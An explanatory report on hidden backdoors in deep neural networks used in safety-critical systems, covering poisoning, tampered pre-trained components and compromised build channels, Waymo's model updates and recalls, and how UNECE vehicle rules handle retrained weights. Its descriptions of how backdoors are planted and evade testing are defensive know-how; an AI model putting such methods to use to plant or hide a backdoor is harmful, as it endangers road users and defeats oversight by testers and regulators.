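# Deep neural networks in safety- and security-critical systems: model updates and hidden backdoors

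## What a backdoor in a deep network is

A deep neural network is a layered mathematical model whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts until the model reproduces a large set of examples. Such networks detect pedestrians for driverless cars, compare travellers' faces with their passport photographs and mark suspicious areas in medical scans. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model works normally, so its owner can test it and use it for years without noticing the backdoor. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of backdoor attacks and defences*, attribute this weakness to the opacity of deep networks and their many redundant neurons, which leave room for hidden behaviour.

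### Training, fine-tuning and updates

An image classifier takes in a picture as a long list of numbers and passes them through its layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. In symbols, layer $i$ computes

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the previous layer's output, $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ the offsets, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per category (stop sign, speed limit, warning), and the highest score is the model's answer.

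Training sets the weights. Developers collect images with the correct answers, called labels, and choose a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from those labels. An algorithm then repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the weights to lower the loss. The developers don't write rules about features such as octagons or red paint. After training, they measure accuracy on images they kept out of training and deploy the model if the score is good enough.

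Training a network from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing, so teams often start from a model that somebody else has trained. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. A model update replaces or retrains a model that is already in service. It changes the model's weights but may leave the rest of the car, border gate or scanner unchanged.

### Why the weights do not read like a program

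In ordinary software, a reviewer can find the line that reads "if the speed exceeds 50, brake" and ask who put it there, but a network's weights contain no such lines. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. A single neuron, the obvious unit to inspect, turns out to respond to several unrelated things. Even a small network that performs modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers worked out only in retrospect. In April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* still described the reverse-engineering of networks as "largely a qualitative science".

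In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, could read and edit the weights of other networks directly. Weights can therefore no longer be called unreadable without qualification. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), GPT-6 Astra repaired a failing controller for a simulated car in one reply by changing 3.5% of the weights.

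*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested the reading half of the claim on a different model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed gave Claude every weight of small image networks, about 125,000 numbers each, and no tools. Claude did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers but was much less reliable at identifying what the networks were for. It mistook a network that sorts satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. These were mostly single runs, and a model that can execute code may do better. Still, Claude read the outer layers closely and only sampled the middle ones, which a search for a planted rule has to cover too.

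### Two numbers that measure a backdoor

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) illustrates a backdoor with a model that classifies horses, dogs and cats correctly unless the picture contains a golden star, in which case it always answers "dog". The star is the trigger, and "dog" is the target outcome, the answer the attacker wants. Some attackers want only a wrong answer and don't mind which one.

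A road-sign classifier shows how the measurements work. Suppose a buyer tests it on 10,000 ordinary photographs and it labels 9,900 correctly. Its clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs without the trigger, is 99%. Now suppose someone photographs 1,000 stop signs that each carry one particular sticker, and the model labels 980 of them as speed limits. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended, is 98%. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the two quantities as

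$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}],$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $T(x)$ the same image with the trigger added. Guo and colleagues leave out of the second count any image that already belongs to the target class, which is sensible: a stickered speed-limit sign that the model reads as a speed limit proves nothing.

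A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs does not limit how often its backdoor works. If one of the buyer's 10,000 test photographs included the sticker, the backdoor would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points. A 99% score already varies by about 0.2 points either way depending on which photographs are in the test. A backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged is called a silent backdoor. A buyer whose contract demands 98% accuracy will accept the model.

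### BadNets and what followed

The worked example is a simplified version of an experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which examined the risks to a user who pays an outside firm to train a network or downloads a trained one. In the first test, on handwritten digits, the backdoored model misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained model. It gave the wrong answer the attacker intended on more than 99% of images containing the trigger.

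Gu and colleagues used a detector trained on 8,612 images of American road signs to sort them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They made three backdoored versions, each with a different sticker as its trigger. The sticker was meant to make the detector classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Model | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
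|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not measured |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb picture | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower picture | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues judged the backdoored networks' average accuracy comparable to that of a network without a backdoor, and close enough to pass a buyer's validation test. But in the network triggered by a bomb sticker, accuracy on speed-limit signs was 12 points lower, so a buyer who checked each class separately would have had reason to be suspicious.

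In another version of the attack, any wrong answer counted as success. The backdoored model classified 1.3% of stickered signs correctly, compared with 82.0% for the model without a backdoor. A sticker that covers part of a sign lowers accuracy by itself, here by about eight points, so the backdoor accounts for only the rest of the drop.

Research has since widened. Abbasi and colleagues describe triggers that range from visible patches to faint overlays, everyday objects and slight distortions of the whole image. They also describe attacks that make object detectors miss objects. They find that many older defences cope with a fixed, reusable patch but struggle when the trigger differs from image to image or when the attacker altered the weights directly. The research gaps they list include threats from suppliers and hardware, defences with provable guarantees, and shared benchmarks across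 vision tasks.

### Three points of entry

A backdoor can first enter through the training data. Poisoning is tampering with training data, or with a pre-trained component, so that the trained model misbehaves. A company that gathers images from the web, contractors or customers' devices depends on people it may never meet. Guo and colleagues distinguish attackers who control part of the training process from those who control all of it, such as a dishonest firm hired to train the model. That firm's customer sees only the finished model and can act only at that stage.

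A bought or downloaded component contains whatever its maker put in it, and fine-tuning does not reliably remove that. In 2017 Gu and colleagues found 22 entries without a checksum in a popular public collection of pre-trained models. A checksum is a short code that lets a user confirm a file is the one its author published. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and nobody mentioned the mismatch in the 24 comments beneath it. Gu and colleagues suspected a forgetful author rather than an attack, but the lack of comment suggests that few people were checking the files.

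*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a commercial scan of 1.41 million repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious for many different reasons. Some of these models contained structures that resemble a backdoor, but no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them, so they are only suspected backdoors.

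The third point of entry is the build and update channel, the software that converts a finished model for a particular chip, packages it and delivers it to devices. Childress and colleagues describe how a compromised compiler or export tool can add a hidden branch to a model after training. Inspecting the training data and original code would then not reveal the backdoor. Each model update travels through this channel again, so a later release could contain a backdoor even if the first was clean.

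How a backdoor is planted also affects what a defender can recover, at least in theory. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain learning algorithms, that an attacker who controls the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who holds the weights and the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get that kind of protection. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is also a method for learning the rule, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and reconstruct the rule. However, the owner of a silently backdoored model has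 no triggered inputs to learn from, and may first obtain some when an accident is investigated.

### Other failures that look similar

An adversarial example is an input crafted to fool a model nobody has tampered with. Researchers have used stickers on stop signs both for adversarial examples and for backdoors. To make an adversarial sticker, the attacker searches for a pattern that exploits a flaw the model already has, and must accept whatever odd pattern the search finds. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the sticker first and then corrupts the model to respond to it, so the sticker can look like anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the two attacks by the access they require. Poisoning a model with a backdoor requires control over both the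 training data and the inputs in use, while an adversarial example requires control over the inputs only.

Nobody causes ordinary model errors on purpose. The 100 signs that the classifier in the worked example got wrong may have been dirty, dark or half hidden by a branch, and a larger test would turn up more errors of the same kind. But backdoors can be hard to tell apart from accidental flaws, because networks that nobody has tampered with also learn odd cues. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Vassilev and colleagues report that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. An accidental shortcut then differs from a planted one in its history, which is a good reason to keep records of where data and models came from.

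A conventional software backdoor, such as a secret password that opens every account, is a set of instructions that a reviewer can in principle find and delete. Most backdoors in deep networks are spread through weights that the network also uses for its legitimate task. Hidden branches fall somewhere between the two because they are part of the model's architecture. Childress and colleagues, who survey these branches, compare them to Ken Thompson's demonstration that a corrupted compiler can insert a backdoor into programs whose source code is clean.

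### Safety and security

In engineering, safety concerns harm that happens without an adversary, such as harm from a worn sensor, a confusing junction, or a rare disease missing from the training set, while security concerns harm that an adversary causes. Many organisations give the two to different teams with different tests, but a backdoor concerns both. It is a security problem because someone plants it on purpose, and a safety problem because it can later cause harm, such as making a car drive through a stop sign, without the attacker being there. By the NIST definition, a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would grow suspicious. Even so, a fleet of cars passes millions of signs, and one of them may carry an innocent sticker that happens to match the trigger.

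Backdoors can also undermine the evidence that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Type approval is an authority's certificate that a vehicle design meets the rules before it is sold. When either one relies on a model's test results, it relies on the weights that were tested. A model update replaces those weights, and high clean accuracy, whether measured before or after the update, does not show what the attack success rate is.

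## Driverless taxis and the models they run

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, keeps its robotaxis in service for years and replaces the models inside them during that time. Each car carries an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. The older of the two ADS generations now in service dates from March 2022. Private cars last much longer, and the average car in the United States is more than twelve years old. A model that drives such a car will probably be replaced many times before the car wears out.

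US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects, so several of Waymo's faults are on public record. They include faults that updates fixed and one that an update caused.

### The fleet and its crash record

Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The fleet had 4,488 cars in November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

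The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers, using about 50 million miles of driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

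This is good evidence that the fleet has crashed less than human drivers do, but weaker evidence about the model driving the cars today. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the current technology may differ from what drove many of those miles. Waymo had counted just over 170 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total came from the following six months. A bad release can also have almost no effect on the crash figures. Waymo's August 2025 release made some cars drive past stopped school buses, but none of those incidents ended in a collision.

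### From sensors to steering

When a robotaxi approaches a school bus that has stopped to let children off, its cameras pick up the flashing red lights, its lidar measures shapes and distances with laser pulses, and its radar tracks speeds, even through heavy rain or fog. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone are not enough for driverless operation at scale. The car also has a detailed map of how the street normally looks, which the software treats as one more input.

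In Waymo's cars, a neural network turns these measurements into a description of the scene, such as where a bus is, whether its stop arm is out and whether a child is beside it. This step is called perception. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the network combines data from all three sensors over time and produces a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that later parts of the model have learned to use. A second network, trained with Google's general-purpose model Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this network can prompt the car to turn round. It is too slow to control the car from moment to moment, so it supplies hints to the faster network.

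Prediction estimates what everyone nearby will do next. Vanhoucke explains in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* that Waymo's researchers have treated this as a language problem, with small movements as words and a road user's path as a sentence. The model learns from recorded traffic which movements tend to follow which. It can forecast several road users together, which matters because what one driver does depends on what the others do. For the school bus, the important prediction is whether it is about to pull away.

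Planning chooses the car's path and speed, in this case to stop and wait. In Waymo's design, the learned component that predicts what other road users will do also proposes the car's path. Control then converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Waymo publishes little about this last step, for which engineers have traditionally written the software by hand from equations of how a car moves.

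Before the car follows a proposed path, what Waymo calls an independent validation layer checks it against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer can block a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Such a layer could in principle stop a backdoored driving model from doing something plainly illegal. But Waymo describes the layer as AI-based too, and has not published how much of it is fixed rules and how much is learned weights.

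### End-to-end driving

An end-to-end system gives most of these steps to one network, which takes in raw sensor data and outputs a path or driving commands. Training adjusts the weights throughout the network, including those in the layers that process the pixels, to reduce errors in the final output. This design is attractive because engineers don't have to decide in advance what perception should report. A hand-designed list of objects may include "pedestrian" but have no way to record that the pedestrian is looking at a phone and drifting towards the kerb. An end-to-end network can learn to use that detail if it helps.

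The drawback is that engineers have fewer intermediate results to check when the car does something odd. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that the best AI models still make things up and that a car has no refresh button. He was describing competitors' designs, so he had an interest in criticizing them.

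Waymo has moved partway towards those designs. It has merged many specialised models into a few large ones and passes training errors back through the whole system. It also keeps explicit outputs, such as objects and road layout, which other software can check.

Tesla has gone further by relying on cameras without lidar and adopting end-to-end networks for its driving software. Its robotaxis and the cars it sells run closely related software. In the cars it sells, the software assists a driver, who must supervise it. The driver is a backup who does not share the model's faults but may react too late if inattentive. Tesla's updates also go to cars that belong to customers, whereas Waymo owns its whole fleet and can change or withdraw every car without asking anyone.

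The design affects how a backdoor would look from outside. If a trigger made a separate sign reader misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the error would appear in the list of objects, where software could compare it with the map. In a pure end-to-end network, the only visible symptom might be the car's failure to brake. Waymo's mixed design falls between these cases because its embeddings pass on information that is not in the readable list.

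### How an update reaches the fleet

Waymo's update cycle begins with a model called the Critic, which reviews millions of miles of the fleet's driving logs each week and flags poor behaviour. Automatic labelling software sorts the selected data. Waymo then generates examples of what the car should have done and trains the model on them. Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, but it now has far more driverless miles, so the model learns largely from the driving of its own earlier versions.

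Waymo starts retraining with "teacher" models that are too large to run in a car. It then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the teachers' behaviour, a technique known as distillation, and installs the students in its vehicles. Waymo also trains the driving model in simulation, using rewards and penalties for its actions.

Simulation is also the main test before release. Replaying a recording is of limited use because the other cars in it do not react to the robotaxi. Waymo therefore uses simulated traffic that does react, so if the robotaxi brakes, the car behind it brakes too. Waymo (2026) describes a newer simulator that can start from a real event and continue it with generated camera and lidar images. This lets engineers test situations that the fleet has rarely or never encountered.

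The Critic then checks whether the new version has fixed the problem. Waymo argues that without a good Critic the driving model would be "grading its own homework". However, the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. If that model has a blind spot, the simulator may fail to generate the scene that would expose it, and the Critic may fail to flag the error. Waymo also uses human judgement and other evaluation methods, which should catch some of these shared errors. A backdoor in the foundation model would still be harder to catch than one in the driving model alone.

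Waymo releases the software in stages once its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. According to the recall filings, one urgent repair reached the affected cars in 12 days and another in 13, while an update that reduced collisions with gates took seven weeks.

Waymo's two essays don't state what thresholds a model must meet before release, how often models are retrained, or when the company would return to an earlier version (a rollback). They also don't explain how Waymo checks the origin of its training data or the integrity of its components and update files. Waymo's system has all three points of entry for a backdoor: the fleet's data, the Gemini-trained component and the update channel. Nothing in the recall filings suggests that anyone has used them, and outsiders have little basis for judging how well Waymo guards them.

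### What the recalls repaired

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and does not always require bringing the car in. Waymo files its notices with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. In several of them, Waymo reported repairs it had already made.

| Recall filed | Fault | Cars | Earliest date given for the fault | Response |
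|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | December 2022 | New software in all cars by December 26, 2024 |
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | August 2025 release | New software in all cars by November 17, 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | April 2026 | Limits on where and when cars drive; software repair in development at filing |
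| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | April 2026 | New software in all cars by June 29, 2026 |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | No driverless freeway trips; software repair in development |
| November 2026 | Mishandled manual traffic control | 4,488 | Not given | New software by November 6, 2026 |

The school-bus recall is the clearest example of an update that introduced a fault. Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature did not cause the fault until the release of August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the system sometimes treated a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights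 were still flashing. The planner worked as its designers had intended, but it was using a different forecast. An engineer who tested the prediction change alone might have seen only an improvement.

Staged release did not catch the fault before Waymo deployed the software broadly in mid-September. The first event Waymo later linked to the fault occurred on September 22. Engineers noticed a rise in such events and found the cause in October. On October 30 a safety committee approved a repair outside the normal release schedule, and the last car received it on November 17, eight weeks after the first event. Police had issued 12 citations by then. The filing does not mention a rollback, which would have restored the old predictions but also undone any other improvements in the August release.

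The repair may not have been enough. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether it had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the repair. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin from January 2026. Neither agency has established the cause, so the later incidents may come from the original fault, an incomplete repair or something else that produces the same visible behavior.

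Other faults lasted longer and had no obvious link to an update. NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains or gates, the first in December 2022, and Waymo disclosed nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers every release from March 2022 until the improved one of November 2024, which suggests that the weakness was present from the start and took more than two years to fix. Waymo says only that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

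Faults in handling construction zones can return after a repair, or at least appear to. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the system failed to recognise the zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software during June and began to return to freeways on June 25. Passenger trips gradually returned in late July, according to Sataua.

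According to Rivers, Waymo reported eight more cases of its cars in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after finding that they kept entering construction zones despite the earlier changes. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in every city. It has reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

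The second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed the software repair two weeks before it announced the recall.

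Waymo first responded to problems with floods and freeways by restricting where its cars could go. On April 20, 2026, an empty robotaxi detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted the whole fleet the same day, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. Such restrictions are quick and don't require a new model, but they depend on knowing where the fault will appear, which the owner of a car with an unknown backdoor would not know.

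Even these filings reveal little about the models. In all four filings from May 2025 to July 2026, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty or marked it "not reported". Waymo gave the school-bus explanation elsewhere on the form, without specifying whether the August change consisted of retrained weights, new code or both.

### One model in every car

Engineers add redundancy with a second component that can take over when the first fails. If each component fails once in a thousand uses, and for unrelated reasons, both fail at the same time only once in a million. This calculation is wrong when the components share a cause of failure. Two copies of one model will make the same mistake on the same input, so the chance that both fail is still about one in a thousand.

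The cars in a robotaxi fleet largely run copies of the same model, so a second car does not provide an independent check on the first. On May 18, for example, seven robotaxis entered the Bay Area construction lanes. Seven human drivers might have judged the cones separately, and some would probably have stayed out.

As a fleet grows, a fault in the model its cars share causes mistakes more often. Suppose the model always mishandles some rare situation and each car encounters that situation once a year. The 1,212 cars in Waymo's May 2025 filing would together make the mistake about three times a day. With the same model, the 4,488 cars in the November 2026 recalls would make it about 12 times a day.

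Ordinary faults also show up sooner in a large fleet, and Waymo can then correct them in every car, which nobody can do with human drivers. Monitoring of cars in service revealed the school-bus fault, for example. Monitoring would help much less with a backdoor that gives no early warning. Any car that encountered the trigger could respond in the same way.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed that cars can also share a weakness outside the driving model. The cut affected 130,000 customers at its peak and darkened traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. No attacker was involved, and the driving model worked in most cases. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the cars got through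 more than 7,000 of them that day.

As a precaution, a car at some dark signals requests confirmation from Waymo before it proceeds, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). These requests are usually occasional and easy to answer, but during the power cut many cars sent them at about the same time, and Waymo could not keep up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually instructed the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

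Waymo responded with another fleet-wide update, this one to help cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". That should reduce the load on remote staff but also leaves more of the decision to the shared model. The construction-zone repair of June 2026 instead gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered a closed area. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

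## How vehicle rules treat an updated driving model

Waymo did not need a regulator's permission to put new driving software in thousands of cars in the United States. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a car needs type approval before sale, and any later change to the car raises the question of whether the approval still holds.

Many of these countries share technical rules negotiated at WP.29, a vehicle-regulation forum run by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). They also recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 agreement.

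Suppose a type-approved car uses a deep network to find people in camera images. The maker learns from road data that the network is often slow to detect wheelchair users at dusk, so it fine-tunes the network on new photographs. This changes only the file of weights, not the code that runs the network. On the maker's test photographs, the share of people detected rises from 98.2% to 98.9%.

Suppose also that a contractor supplied some of the new photographs and someone there poisoned them. The updated detector misses anyone wearing a certain printed pattern. None of the test photographs contains the pattern, so the tests do not trigger the backdoor.

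### Cybersecurity and the list of threats

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the maker to run a cybersecurity management system, which it defines as "a systematic risk-based approach defining organisational processes, responsibilities and governance". An approval authority assesses the company and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The maker also needs approval for each vehicle type. To get it, the maker must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test the protections. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle.

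After approval, the maker must notify the authority of any modification to the vehicle that "affects its technical performance with respect to cybersecurity" or alters the required documents. The authority can accept the change under the existing approval or assess it further. For the pedestrian detector, the maker could reasonably conclude that no notification is needed, because the car has the same computers, connections and encryption as before, and better detection at dusk looks like a safety matter rather than a cybersecurity one.

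However, the poisoned photographs are an attack, and the regulation's annex lists threats that every maker must consider. Neither the annex nor the rest of the regulation mentions training data or model weights. The regulation mentions "backdoors" only as a way for an intruder to get into a server. Three entries in the annex describe threats similar to the detector's problem.

| Threat in the annex | Required protection | How it applies to the poisoned detector |
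|---|---|---|
| Software "manipulated before the update process" | Secure update procedures | Arguably fits, but secure delivery does not undo the poisoning |
| Hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack" | Best practice in development | Fits if the maker treats training photographs as part of development |
| Falsified settings for key functions, such as brake data | Access control | Fits poorly, because the maker's own training changed the weights |

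Secure delivery usually relies on a digital signature, which lets the car confirm that a file came from the maker and that nobody has altered it since. Here the maker would unknowingly sign the poisoned weights, and every car would accept them because the signature would be valid.

The regulation's general duties are broader. The maker must consider "any other relevant risk", so a maker that knows about data poisoning must assess it. It must also manage risks from suppliers, and it must keep monitoring cars on the road for attacks and report the results to the authority at least once a year. How thoroughly this work is checked depends on the inspectors. The regulation requires them to have cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment, but it does not require them to know about machine learning.

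### Software updates and existing approvals

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), in force since January 2021, deals with updates directly. It counts both digital data and instructions as software, so a new file of weights is a software update even when the code is unchanged. Like Regulation 155, it does not mention training data or weights.

The maker needs a software update management system, a set of documented processes for preparing, checking and delivering updates. In the Netherlands, the vehicle authority, RDW, audits these processes and issues a certificate if they comply. According to RDW's *Software updates*, the system must cover development, production and the period after production.

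The maker must "assess for every update whether it affects the existing type approval", according to *UNECE R156*, a guide from the software company itemis. This duty applies to updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

The maker must also be able to show which software versions correspond to an identifier called an RXSWIN. A car can have several RXSWINs, because each belongs to the approval under one UN regulation, such as the steering or braking regulation. According to a working paper on GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, the amended regulation requires an RXSWIN for every approval that the maker assesses during an update to registered cars, except for systems the maker doesn't plan to update.

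Regulation 156 also requires protection for the integrity of updates. An investigator could use a checksum of the weights file to determine whether a car had the old detector or the new one, but not to learn anything about the photographs used in training.

To assess the new detector, the maker would first list the approvals that depend on it. If the automatic emergency brake uses the detector, these include the approval under UN Regulation 152. The maker might repeat the braking tests, find that the car still stops for the test dummies, record that the approval holds and send the new weights to the fleet. If the update did affect the approval, the maker would need an extension from the authority, but the maker makes that initial judgement itself. The authority audits how the maker reaches these judgements and does not necessarily review each one.

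Governments designed type approval for new cars and are still adapting it to cars already on the road. In April 2026 France proposed letting manufacturers seek separate approvals for software versions meant for vehicles already registered, without duplicating tests. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that indexes UN working papers, also lists a plan to number approval extensions so that they account for software updates.

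### Supervised driving and small driverless fleets

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and brake while a driver supervises. It includes requirements on monitoring, software identification and modifications. Manufacturers must demonstrate their safety management system to the authority every three years. They must report on the driving system's performance every year, but only until production of the vehicle ends.

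Cars stay on the road much longer than that. A paper submitted to a WP.29 working party in May 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, asked for guidance on the legal basis for duties that continue after production. Under Regulation 155, the post-production phase lasts until no vehicle of the type is still operating. If the new detector arrived five years after the last car left the factory, Regulation 155 would still require monitoring for attacks, but the annual reports under Regulation 171 would have stopped.

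The European Union has its own approval rules for fully driverless systems, in Regulation 2022/1426. They cover the maker's safety management system, the validation of simulations and the data makers must report once the cars are in use. The EU AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in vehicles to type-approval law. Under the 2022 rules, makers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* opened the way to unlimited numbers for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The European Commission described this as a first step, and the limit remains for robotaxis.

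The amendment also requires the maker's safety management system to extend, through contracts or other arrangements, to "any organization involved in the development" of the driving system. This clause comes closest to addressing the poisoned photographs. It does not mention training data, but a contractor that supplies training photographs is arguably such an organization.

The amendment lists test scenarios for valet parking, including small objects on ramps and behind bends, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. A manufacturer could rerun such tests after retraining a detector, which would reveal a general loss of accuracy but would reveal the backdoor only if one of the test objects carried its trigger pattern.

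### The draft regulation for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. There are two texts with harmonised technical requirements, because governments regulate cars in different ways. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise type approvals under the 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties voted for the global regulation, including China, the EU, Japan, Russia and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

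Regulation 185 is still a draft. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the new rules were expected to enter into force in roughly a month, but the UN Secretary-General did not receive the text until 28 July. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, opened a six-month period for objections. The regulation becomes law at the end of that period, realistically the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object.

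The draft covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It relies mainly on the maker's safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring. A Japanese delegate told WP.29 in March that these matter more in the new rules than strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The required level of safety is at least that of a competent and careful human driver, and the maker has to explain how it applies that standard.

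Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". In the safety case, the maker has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The maker must also show that its simulations are credible. An authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or extra tests.

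The safety case for the pedestrian detector might include the claim that the car detects people early enough to stop. The old test results would support that claim only for the old weights. After retraining, the maker would need new results for both the detector and the whole car, because detecting people earlier can also change when the car brakes. Waymo's school-bus fault began in a similar way.

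In-service monitoring could catch some of the problems that the tests miss. The European Commission has used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to study measures that might reveal danger before a crash. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Such measures could show that a retrained detector makes a car follow too closely or brake late, but they would not reveal a silent backdoor.

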